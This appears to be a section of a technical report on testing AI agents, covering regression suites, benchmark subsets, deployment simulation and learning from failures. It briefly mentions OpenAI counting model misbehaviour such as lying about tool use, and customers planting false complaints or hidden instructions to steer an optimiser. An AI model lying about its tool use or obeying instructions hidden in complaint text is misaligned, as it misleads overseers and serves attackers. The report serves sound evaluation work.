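Coding agents already have many automated tests, but most check the harness's code, not how well the agent works. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 35 successive releases of the harness of Qwen Code, a command-line coding agent. They kept the model fixed and ran each release on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

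The success rate did not improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. In every specific decline that Ben Sghaier and colleagues documented, the code had passed all of the project's automated checks. With only 50 tasks, the study could have missed a real gain of several points, but it shows that a harness can pass its functional tests and still become worse or more expensive to use. The declines were most often associated with changes to the code that communicates with the model or manages its context. After such changes, the shop should run the whole agent on its tests and record the cost as well as the result.

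An overall score can also hide a serious fault. Zhang, Wang and Lei's company, Lumivate, runs an agent that takes food and drink orders and must not place one before the customer confirms it. The agent sometimes broke this rule, so the developers made a series of fixes, which overcorrected. In about half of the rounds during the affected period, the agent placed no order even though the customer had explicitly confirmed it. The overall score that a language model gave the conversations barely changed, and the developers found the fault only through exhaustive human review.

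Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each part of the agent. Their suite has 238 tests in 23 groups, and 225 of the tests run in 2.4 seconds because they do not call a language model. To check the suite, they deliberately broke seven parts, one at a time. In six cases, the overall pass rate fell by only 1.7 to 5.9 points, while the pass rate for the broken part fell by 25 to 91 points. The large drops are partly by design, since the developers wrote each group to test a particular part. The small overall drops are the more useful finding, because a team that watched only the overall pass rate could mistake them for noise.

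The suite did less well with real faults. Zhang and colleagues restored two old faults from the agent's history, and neither changed any test result. The group meant to cover the confirmation fault had no tests, though the suite reports an empty group as uncovered rather than giving it full marks. The developers had written the tests for other past faults while repairing them, so catching those faults again would prove little. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fair trial needs faults discovered after the tests were frozen, which applies the assignment rule to the test suite itself.

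### Nightly comparisons with an earlier version

Explyt, the company behind AgentLens, sells a coding agent and uses the benchmark to test it. The first public set has 16 scenarios, based on interviews with programmers and on the anonymised summaries. A language model plays the user twice in each scenario, once neutral and once rude, which makes 32 conversations per run. Language models then review each full record, and automatic checks verify the result where possible.

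Every night and every week, the pipeline compares the current agent with a stored reference run, called the anchor run. One weekly comparison exposed a fault in which concurrent tool calls interfered with each other and crashed the agent. The final answer looked almost normal, and the version that crashed did better than the other in four of the five review categories, so an average could easily have hidden the problem. The written review described the crash and gave its location in the record.

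A single failed test would have been much weaker evidence. When Podivilov and colleagues ran the same mid-range model five times, 15 of the 32 conversations passed the automatic checks every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. But the overall quality score was stable, with a standard deviation of 0.94 points out of 100. So the shop can learn something from a small change in the average over many tests, but it should rerun a failed test before treating the failure as a regression.

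Explyt has a commercial interest in the ranking. With Claude Opus 4.7, its own agent scored 81.5 and Claude Code scored 76.2, but with the smaller Haiku 4.5, Claude Code scored higher than Explyt's agent. The account of the crash is more convincing than the ranking because it reports a fault in Explyt's own product.

*AgentEval* reports a four-month pilot with 18 engineers in which the system flagged 23 possible regressions before release. Eight were genuine, 12 were borderline and 3 were false alarms, so the engineers had to investigate about three alerts for each clear regression. To save time, Guo and colleagues first run 10 quick cases, which take less than five minutes, and continue with 100 or more only if those pass.

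### Running only part of the suite

At Meta, one run of a 519-question benchmark for a data-analysis agent takes about three hours. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tested whether a smaller selection of questions could replace the full set. It used 574 past runs from 52 days of development, calibrating its methods on the first half and testing them on the second.

A random sample of 200 questions estimated the full score with an average error of 1.8 points. A fixed subset of the same size that covered all levels of difficulty reduced the error to 1.4 points, and a method that chose each question based on earlier answers, also using 200 questions, reduced it to 1.0. Meta still adopted the fixed subsets because they are simpler to run and make it easy to compare individual questions between versions.

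A subset that estimates the score well may still miss regressions, and She and Lin did not measure how well it catches them. If a change breaks only one of the 519 questions, a subset of 200 will miss it about 61% of the time. They also tried reusing old results for questions that nearly always pass. This method is especially unsuitable for a regression suite, because such a suite consists almost entirely of those questions.

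She and Lin recommend occasionally running the full benchmark to check the estimate. In an improvement loop, this check would also reveal adaptive overfitting to the subset, as long as the other 319 questions have not guided the search.

### Tests from everyday use at Cursor and OpenAI

Some companies build tests from ordinary work as well as from failures. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, takes the tasks in CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that a program traces finished code back to the request that produced it. The request becomes the task, and the code becomes the reference answer. Cursor replaces tasks every two to three months, according to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026).

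This avoids most of the work of writing tests, but it leaves out requests that never led to finished code, including those where the agent failed and the engineer gave up. Cursor also runs controlled experiments with live users. Jain reports that these catch regressions where an answer passes the automatic grader but is less helpful to the developer.

CursorBench's tasks leaked even though they are private. *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that training for the model, which Cursor developed with SpaceXAI, had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase. Cursor left the CursorBench score out of the announcement and removed the data for future models. It later listed the model on the CursorBench 3.2 leaderboard with a warning. At the high setting, Grok 4.5 scored 66.7%, the same as Claude Opus 5, but nobody knows how much the leak contributed to Grok's score.

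The next version of the benchmark, CursorBench 4.0, does not settle the question because its ranking does not include Grok 4.5. Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting scored 46.6%, down from 70.0% on version 3.2, mainly because the new tasks are longer and harder, but there is no equivalent drop for Grok 4.5 to compare with this. The shop runs the same risk if it trains a model on its conversation logs or lets the agent search them, so it would first have to remove the sealed cases and their near-copies from those logs.

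OpenAI uses past conversations to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. Its method, Deployment Simulation, replays them with the new model before release and counts problems in 20 categories, such as lying about tool use. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve models, after automatically removing identifying information.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they looked at real usage data. Among the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Tests based on deliberately difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. There were few such changes. In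 the accompanying paper, the simulation's estimate was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in 8 of 11 cases.

A sample of ordinary conversations suits the shop's sealed set because it can show how common a failure is, which a collection of complaints cannot. Longer conversations can't always be replayed, though, because the new agent may ask a question the old agent never asked, such as which card the customer used, and there is no recorded reply to it. The shop would then need a simulated customer for the rest of the conversation, and that customer may behave differently from a real one.

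### Unreported failures, privacy and false complaints

Customers rarely complain about mistakes in their favour. If the agent had refunded the full €80 to the bank card, the customer would have turned €30 of shop credit into cash and had no reason to write in. Anthropic warns that user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. An optimiser that learns only from complaints could therefore make the agent steadily more generous.

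Automatic review does not fully solve this. Zhang and colleagues cite a related study of their ordering agent in which a language-model judge found no failures in 100 rounds, while people found 23 defects. Random checks by people are slower but give a known chance of detection. If a fault affects 1% of conversations, the shop would have to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

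Privacy limits who can check the results. OpenAI acknowledges that labs usually cannot share real conversations with outside researchers, so the most informative evidence often stays inside the company that built the model. For the shop, removing names may not be enough if a rare product and an exact delivery date still identify the buyer. Replacing those details too is safer, but the edited case is only a useful test if the old agent still fails on it.

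Customers could also plant false cases. Someone might complain repeatedly that the agent wrongly refused a refund, hoping the shop will add a test that requires one. If it did, the shop's optimiser would look for changes that make the agent grant such refunds, and any later change that reversed this would fail the test. The shop must therefore take the correct outcome from the order records and the returns policy, never from the complaint alone. Limiting the number of cases per customer would make repeated complaints less effective. The optimiser should also treat complaint text as data, because an attacker could hide instructions in it.

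### Retiring old cases

A regression suite grows by default. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* recommends that the team responsible for an incident write a test for it, which then stays in the suite. This preserves knowledge people would otherwise forget, but every new test adds running costs and another possible false alarm. If a healthy agent passes each test 99% of the time, independently of the others, it passes a full suite of 50 tests in 61% of runs and a full suite of 200 in only 13%.

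The shop can reduce false alarms by blocking a change only if the same test fails twice in a row. With 200 such tests, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 2%. But a change that makes the agent fail a test half the time would now get past that test in three out of four runs. For expensive mistakes, such as refunds to a stranger's card, a single failure should stop the release until someone has looked at it.

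Benchmarks and regression suites need different rules for easy tasks. Terminal-Bench removed saturated tasks in version 4.0, which makes sense for a benchmark that compares agents. In a regression suite, however, a pass rate near 100% is the goal. Anthropic suggests that once an agent has mastered a task, the task should move from the set that measures progress to the regression suite, to check whether the agent can still do it reliably.

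The shop can run a test less often once it has passed for months, merge tests for failures with the same cause, and delete or rewrite any test that no longer matches its policy. If the shop starts refunding all returns as shop credit, the gift-card test will mark correct behaviour as wrong until someone changes it. A retired regression test can't become a sealed test, even years later, because the agent may still contain the instruction that someone wrote to pass it.

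## Experiments on what can be learned from failures

*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents that learn from their failures also get better at tasks they have not tried. The agents went on to complete some of the tasks they had failed, but their scores on new tasks barely improved and often fell.

### Repaired tasks and new tasks

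The study used ten language models with frozen parameters and three ways of storing experience. ReasoningBank adds notes to a memory and looks up the relevant ones for each task. SkillOpt edits an instruction document and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a validation set. Evo-Harness maintains general strategies and separate procedures for recurring types of tasks.

| Environment | Failed tasks to learn from | Hidden tasks |
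|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 200 | 134 |
| τ²-Bench-Verified (customer service) | Up to 50 | 100 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 80 | 80 |
| WebArena-Verified (four websites) | Up to 30 per site | 27 to 47 per site |

Zhao and colleagues deliberately made the conditions hard. They ran each model three times on a pool of tasks and kept only the tasks it failed all three times. The agent started with no stored experience, worked through these tasks in order, and learned only from the ones it failed again. It never received a verdict, a score or a correct solution. After each update, it tried the tasks used for that update once more. At several points, the researchers froze the agent and ran it once on the hidden tasks.

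On the four websites, agents solved 3.5% to 15.4% of their failed tasks on the retry, but most finished at or below their initial score on the hidden tasks. For example, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 11.1% of its failed tasks on the copy of Reddit, while its hidden score fell from 55.6% to 48.1%. That drop is only two of 27 tasks, so the pattern across many models is better evidence than any single result. Exceptions included Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt, which improved from 21.6% to 32.2% on WebShop, though GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness fell from 31.1% to 23.8% there.

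More experience did not help in a longer run, in which three models worked through 800 failed ALFWorld tasks with each of the three methods. Qwen3.5-27B with Evo-Harness declined further on the hidden tasks, and Qwen3.5-4B with SkillOpt levelled off, although both repaired some of their failures.

### Wrong lessons and narrow lessons

Three annotators traced how agents turned failed attempts into lessons, and found four kinds of error. Each rate is the share of reviewed updates that contained that error, across 11 combinations of model, method and environment. One update could contain several errors.

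| Error | Example | Share of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting a harmful step as a success | Praising an exhaustive search that used up the available steps | 20–44% |
| Blaming the wrong cause | Overlooking that the agent had opened the wrong category page | 25–53% |
| Losing a condition | "Go back before a new search" becomes "always go back" | 20–35% |
| Giving harmful instructions | Handing a customer to a person after three failed explanations | 23–43% |

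The last example affected later conversations. In one, a customer asked for step-by-step help with data roaming. The agent was about to give it, but then recalled the rule about three explanations and transferred the customer with several possible repairs untried. Nobody reran the conversation without the rule, so the agent might have failed even without it.

Even when Zhao and colleagues kept only lessons that people had verified, the agents' final hidden scores were no better than with no lessons in four of the five combinations of model, method and environment tested. The agents did repair slightly more of their old failures. Many correct lessons applied only to particular steps of the original task. In the shop, "refund €30 to the gift card" is correct for one order, but the agent needs the rule for every split payment.

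### What successful attempts add

The researchers then relaxed the conditions for Qwen3.5-27B. Verdicts improved its hidden scores somewhat, as did letting the agent return to a failed task and experiment. Learning from successful attempts helped considerably more. They show a whole sequence of steps that works, while a failed attempt may show only which step went wrong.

This comparison is somewhat biased against failures, because the successful attempts came from tasks the model had solved three times out of three, while the failures came from tasks it had never solved. The tasks therefore differed in difficulty too. The main setting is also harsher than most product development, where teams usually know which attempts failed and often why. The shop can check its order records to see which card should have received the money, and a developer can correct a bad lesson before the agent uses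 it. The results therefore show the risk of learning from failures without supervision more than they predict what would happen at the shop.

Failure lessons can also help if the agent sees them at the right time. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that watches an agent and shows it a few relevant lessons only when the agent appears stuck or mistaken. The monitor stores a new lesson only after checking that the agent recovered. Both this system and ACE, which shows the agent its whole playbook throughout, learned from 50 tasks and then worked on 50 others.

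| Agent | WebShop score | Mind2Web Replay score |
|---|---|---|
| No stored lessons | 0.186 | 0.421 |
| ACE | 0.335 | 0.562 |
| ACE without its failure lessons | 0.391 | 0.643 |
| Sentry | 0.495 | 0.729 |

ACE did better after Ji and colleagues removed its lessons about failures, which suggests the lessons did more harm than good when they were always visible. Sentry also makes the agent correct invalid actions and keeps learning during the test, so its higher score does not come from stored lessons alone. The shop could apply the same idea by showing the lesson about split payments only when an order has two payment methods.

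### Why old failures seem to improve by themselves

A test set made only of failures has a further problem, because an agent's result on a task varies between attempts. Suppose the shop has 1,000 test requests. Its agent passes each of 500 easy requests 90% of the time and each of 500 hard ones 30% of the time. The developers collect every request the agent fails in one run, then run the same agent on those requests again.

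| Requests | Failed on the first run | Passed on the second run |
|---|---|---|
| 500 easy | 50 | 45 |
| 500 hard | 350 | 105 |
| Total | 400 | 150 |

The unchanged agent goes from 0% to 37.5% on this set. If the developers had made a useless edit between the two runs, they might have credited it with 150 repairs. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When people select cases for an extreme result, part of that result is usually luck, which does not repeat.

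Collecting only repeated failures reduces the effect but does not remove it. About 172 of the 1,000 requests would fail three times in a row, and although almost all of these are hard, the unchanged agent would still pass 30% of them on a fourth attempt. Some of the repairs that Zhao and colleagues counted may also be luck, because their main experiment did not retry the same tasks without the new lessons. Their hidden tasks do not have this problem, since nobody chose them for having failed.

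The same effect occurs in the benchmark *Humanity's Last Exam*. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested each proposed question on several leading models and rejected those the models could answer. Models still scored above zero on the finished set, which the researchers attribute to random variation in the models' answers. They warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

### Comparing a repair with another attempt

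The remedy is to run the unchanged agent again alongside the new version. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Repair or Resample?* with 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems working on web tasks. They gave each method up to three further attempts.

| Method | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| Run again without any guidance | 6.9% |
| Ask the system to reflect on its mistakes | 4.3% |
| Have a separate critic give advice | 3.7% |

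Without the first row, the other two methods would seem to have repaired about 4% of failures, but they did no better than another attempt. The repair rates are low because the tasks were hard; only 11% of first runs succeeded. Some successes were also due to luck. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 39 failed at least once. An agent tested only on its past successes will therefore seem to get worse even if it hasn't changed.

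Retries fix more failures when the tasks are easier. In *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 157 of 640 simple computer tasks on the first attempt. Retrying up to five times, with no memory of earlier attempts, solved 76 of them. Bai and colleagues compared this baseline with three methods that take notes on failures, using three models in two environments. None beat plain retries in all six combinations. On WebShop, notes from the Reflexion method raised the success rate by 16 points with GPT-5.4 nano but lowered it by 4 with GLM-4.7-FlashX. One possible reason for the drop is that a wrong explanation of the first failure keeps the agent from trying something else.

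Luan and colleagues also replayed the recorded steps of a failed run up to a suspicious one, gave the system a specific instruction there, and let it continue. This repaired 20.1% of the failures in a single attempt, compared with 3.7% when they intervened at a random step. Replaying the earlier steps makes the comparison more precise because only the rest of the run can vary.

A fair test for the shop would run the old and new versions several times each on the 400 failures. The original run can't serve as the old version's score, because the developers chose these requests because they failed in that run. If the old version passes 150 on average and the new one 190, the change has repaired about 40.

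### Adding a random sample of ordinary requests

Even a fair comparison on past failures can favour a harmful change, such as one that makes the agent better at hard requests but less reliable on easy ones.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on easy requests | 90% | 75% |
| Pass rate on hard requests | 30% | 40% |
| Passed, out of the 400 earlier failures | 150 | 178 |
| Passed, out of all 1,000 requests | 600 | 575 |

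The new version does better than the old one on the failure set but worse overall, because only 50 of the 400 failures are easy requests. The shop also needs to test requests that used to pass.

It could rerun a random 100 of those 600 together with the 400 failures, and count each of the 100 results six times. The expected totals are again 600 and 575. A sample of 100 would detect a large loss, but reliably detecting one of 2.5 points would take more requests. *ProEval* (2026) describes similar corrections for tests that researchers choose unevenly, giving each result a weight that depends on how likely the test was to be chosen.

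The weights work because the developers know how they chose the requests. They cannot reweight complaints this way because they do not know how likely a customer is to report a failure. They need a separate random sample of ordinary conversations, chosen whether or not anyone complained.

Finding failures and estimating a pass rate require different samples, even from the same benchmark. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing part of a benchmark without first running the agent. On SWE-bench Verified, 53.0% of the tasks that a language model had picked as difficult led to failures, compared with 27.4% of a random sample. The difficult tasks are better for finding failures, but using them to estimate the agent's overall failure rate would give nearly double the true figure.

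Sorting tasks into categories and taking one from each in turn gave the most accurate estimate of the pass rate on five of ten benchmarks. With 100 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, this method estimated GPT-5.2 Codex's full score to within 0.8 points and cut the cost from $225 to $47. A random sample is still the safer default for the shop because it does not depend on choosing the right categories.

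### Dynabench

Researchers built benchmarks from failures before agents began to improve themselves. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a website where people try to write examples that a language model gets wrong.

1. A person writes an example and immediately sees the model's answer.
2. If the model is wrong, other people check that the example and its correct answer are sound.
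3. Researchers add the verified examples to the data and train a stronger model.
4. The next round starts with the new model.

The first four tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions, recognising sentiment and detecting hate speech. People fooled the models with 33% to 44% of their examples, but because they were trying to cause errors, these figures are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use. Examples for one of the data sets cost about $1.00 each, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for two conventional data sets, and the price tends to rise as models become harder to fool.

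Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that examples written to fool a model can be unnatural. They also warn that progress could become circular, with a new model forgetting what an earlier one learned because people now concentrate on a different weakness. They recommend testing on all earlier rounds and adding naturally collected data, so that the results cover both average and worst cases. In earlier work on question answering, training only on adversarial examples made models worse on ordinary questions, but training on both kinds avoided this.

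### When progress can stall

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked how far this process can go under ideal conditions. In their model, people find every error the current classifier makes, and a perfect classifier exists. Each new classifier has an error rate of at most ε on its training data, which mixes the original data with the errors of all earlier classifiers in equal parts. The final answer is a majority vote of the classifiers.

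Three rounds reduce the error from about ε to the order of ε², as long as the original data resemble the cases of interest. A short calculation shows why when the two have the same distribution.

- The first classifier is wrong on at most ε of all cases.
- The second trains on data of which half are the first one's errors, so it repeats at most 2ε of those errors. Both are wrong on at most 2ε² of all cases.
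- The third trains on three equal parts. By the same reasoning, it shares errors with the first on at most 3ε² of cases and with the second on at most 6ε².

The vote is wrong only when at least two classifiers are wrong, which happens in at most 11ε² of cases. If ε is 1%, the vote's error rate is at most 0.11%.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the error remains at ε²/8 or more, however many further rounds follow and however the votes are weighted. Later classifiers can misclassify examples that earlier ones got right. In simulations with CIFAR-10 images and a set of sentence pairs, the error also stayed above zero, although a perfect score was possible.

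A more complex design reduces the error further, to the order of ε³. It runs three cycles of three rounds, takes a vote within each cycle, and collects the errors of that vote for the next cycle. A final vote combines the three cycles. This design takes nine rounds of data collection instead of three, and a third layer would take 27. The rounds must run in sequence because two groups working separately might find the same errors.

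Wrong labels cause a different problem, because no classifier can learn randomly labelled examples. These examples keep appearing among the errors and come to make up a substantial part of the data. Suppose 20 of the shop's 1,000 tests have a faulty check that no correct answer can pass, and the agent passes 95% of the rest. It fails 49 sound tests and all 20 faulty ones, so 29% of its failures come from faulty tests. Once the developers have fixed the agent so that it passes 40 of those 49 sound tests, faulty tests account for 69% of the remaining failures. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found a similar concentration of faulty tasks among those its model kept failing. Developers should therefore check a test that keeps failing before they change the agent again.

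Repeated rounds looked more useful in a longer experiment. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) had people write statements about ten paragraphs over 20 rounds, either trying to fool a model or working without one. In the first four rounds, models trained on statements written without a model did best. By the end, models trained on statements written to fool a regularly updated model made 26% fewer errors than that group on a separate test written by experts.

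This is consistent with the theory, which shows that progress can stall but not that it always will. The experiment also used only ten paragraphs, which made it easier to cover most kinds of error than it would be in open-ended use. The adversarial examples were useful for training, but Wallace and colleagues measured the improvement on a different kind of test, made up of statements that their experts had written without a model to fool.

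### Uses for a set of past failures

A set of past failures is well suited to preventing recurrence. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes a 500-task run in which 115 of an agent's 142 failures (81%) resembled at least one later failure, although the agent had added lessons in between. The comparison relied on automatic descriptions of the errors, and there was no run without lessons to show how many failures the lessons had prevented. Still, writing down a lesson does not guarantee that the failure is fixed, and a regression test at least shows when it returns.

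Failures also reveal kinds of request that the test set lacks. If split payments make up 1% of conversations, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 37% chance of containing none. The developers can learn that the category exists from a single complaint. They can then look for ordinary split-payment requests, including ones the agent handled correctly, and add some to the selection set.

No matter how many failures the shop collects, it cannot tell from them alone how often the agent succeeds. The shop should keep the result on past failures separate from the pass rate on a random sample, and use only the random sample to estimate overall performance.
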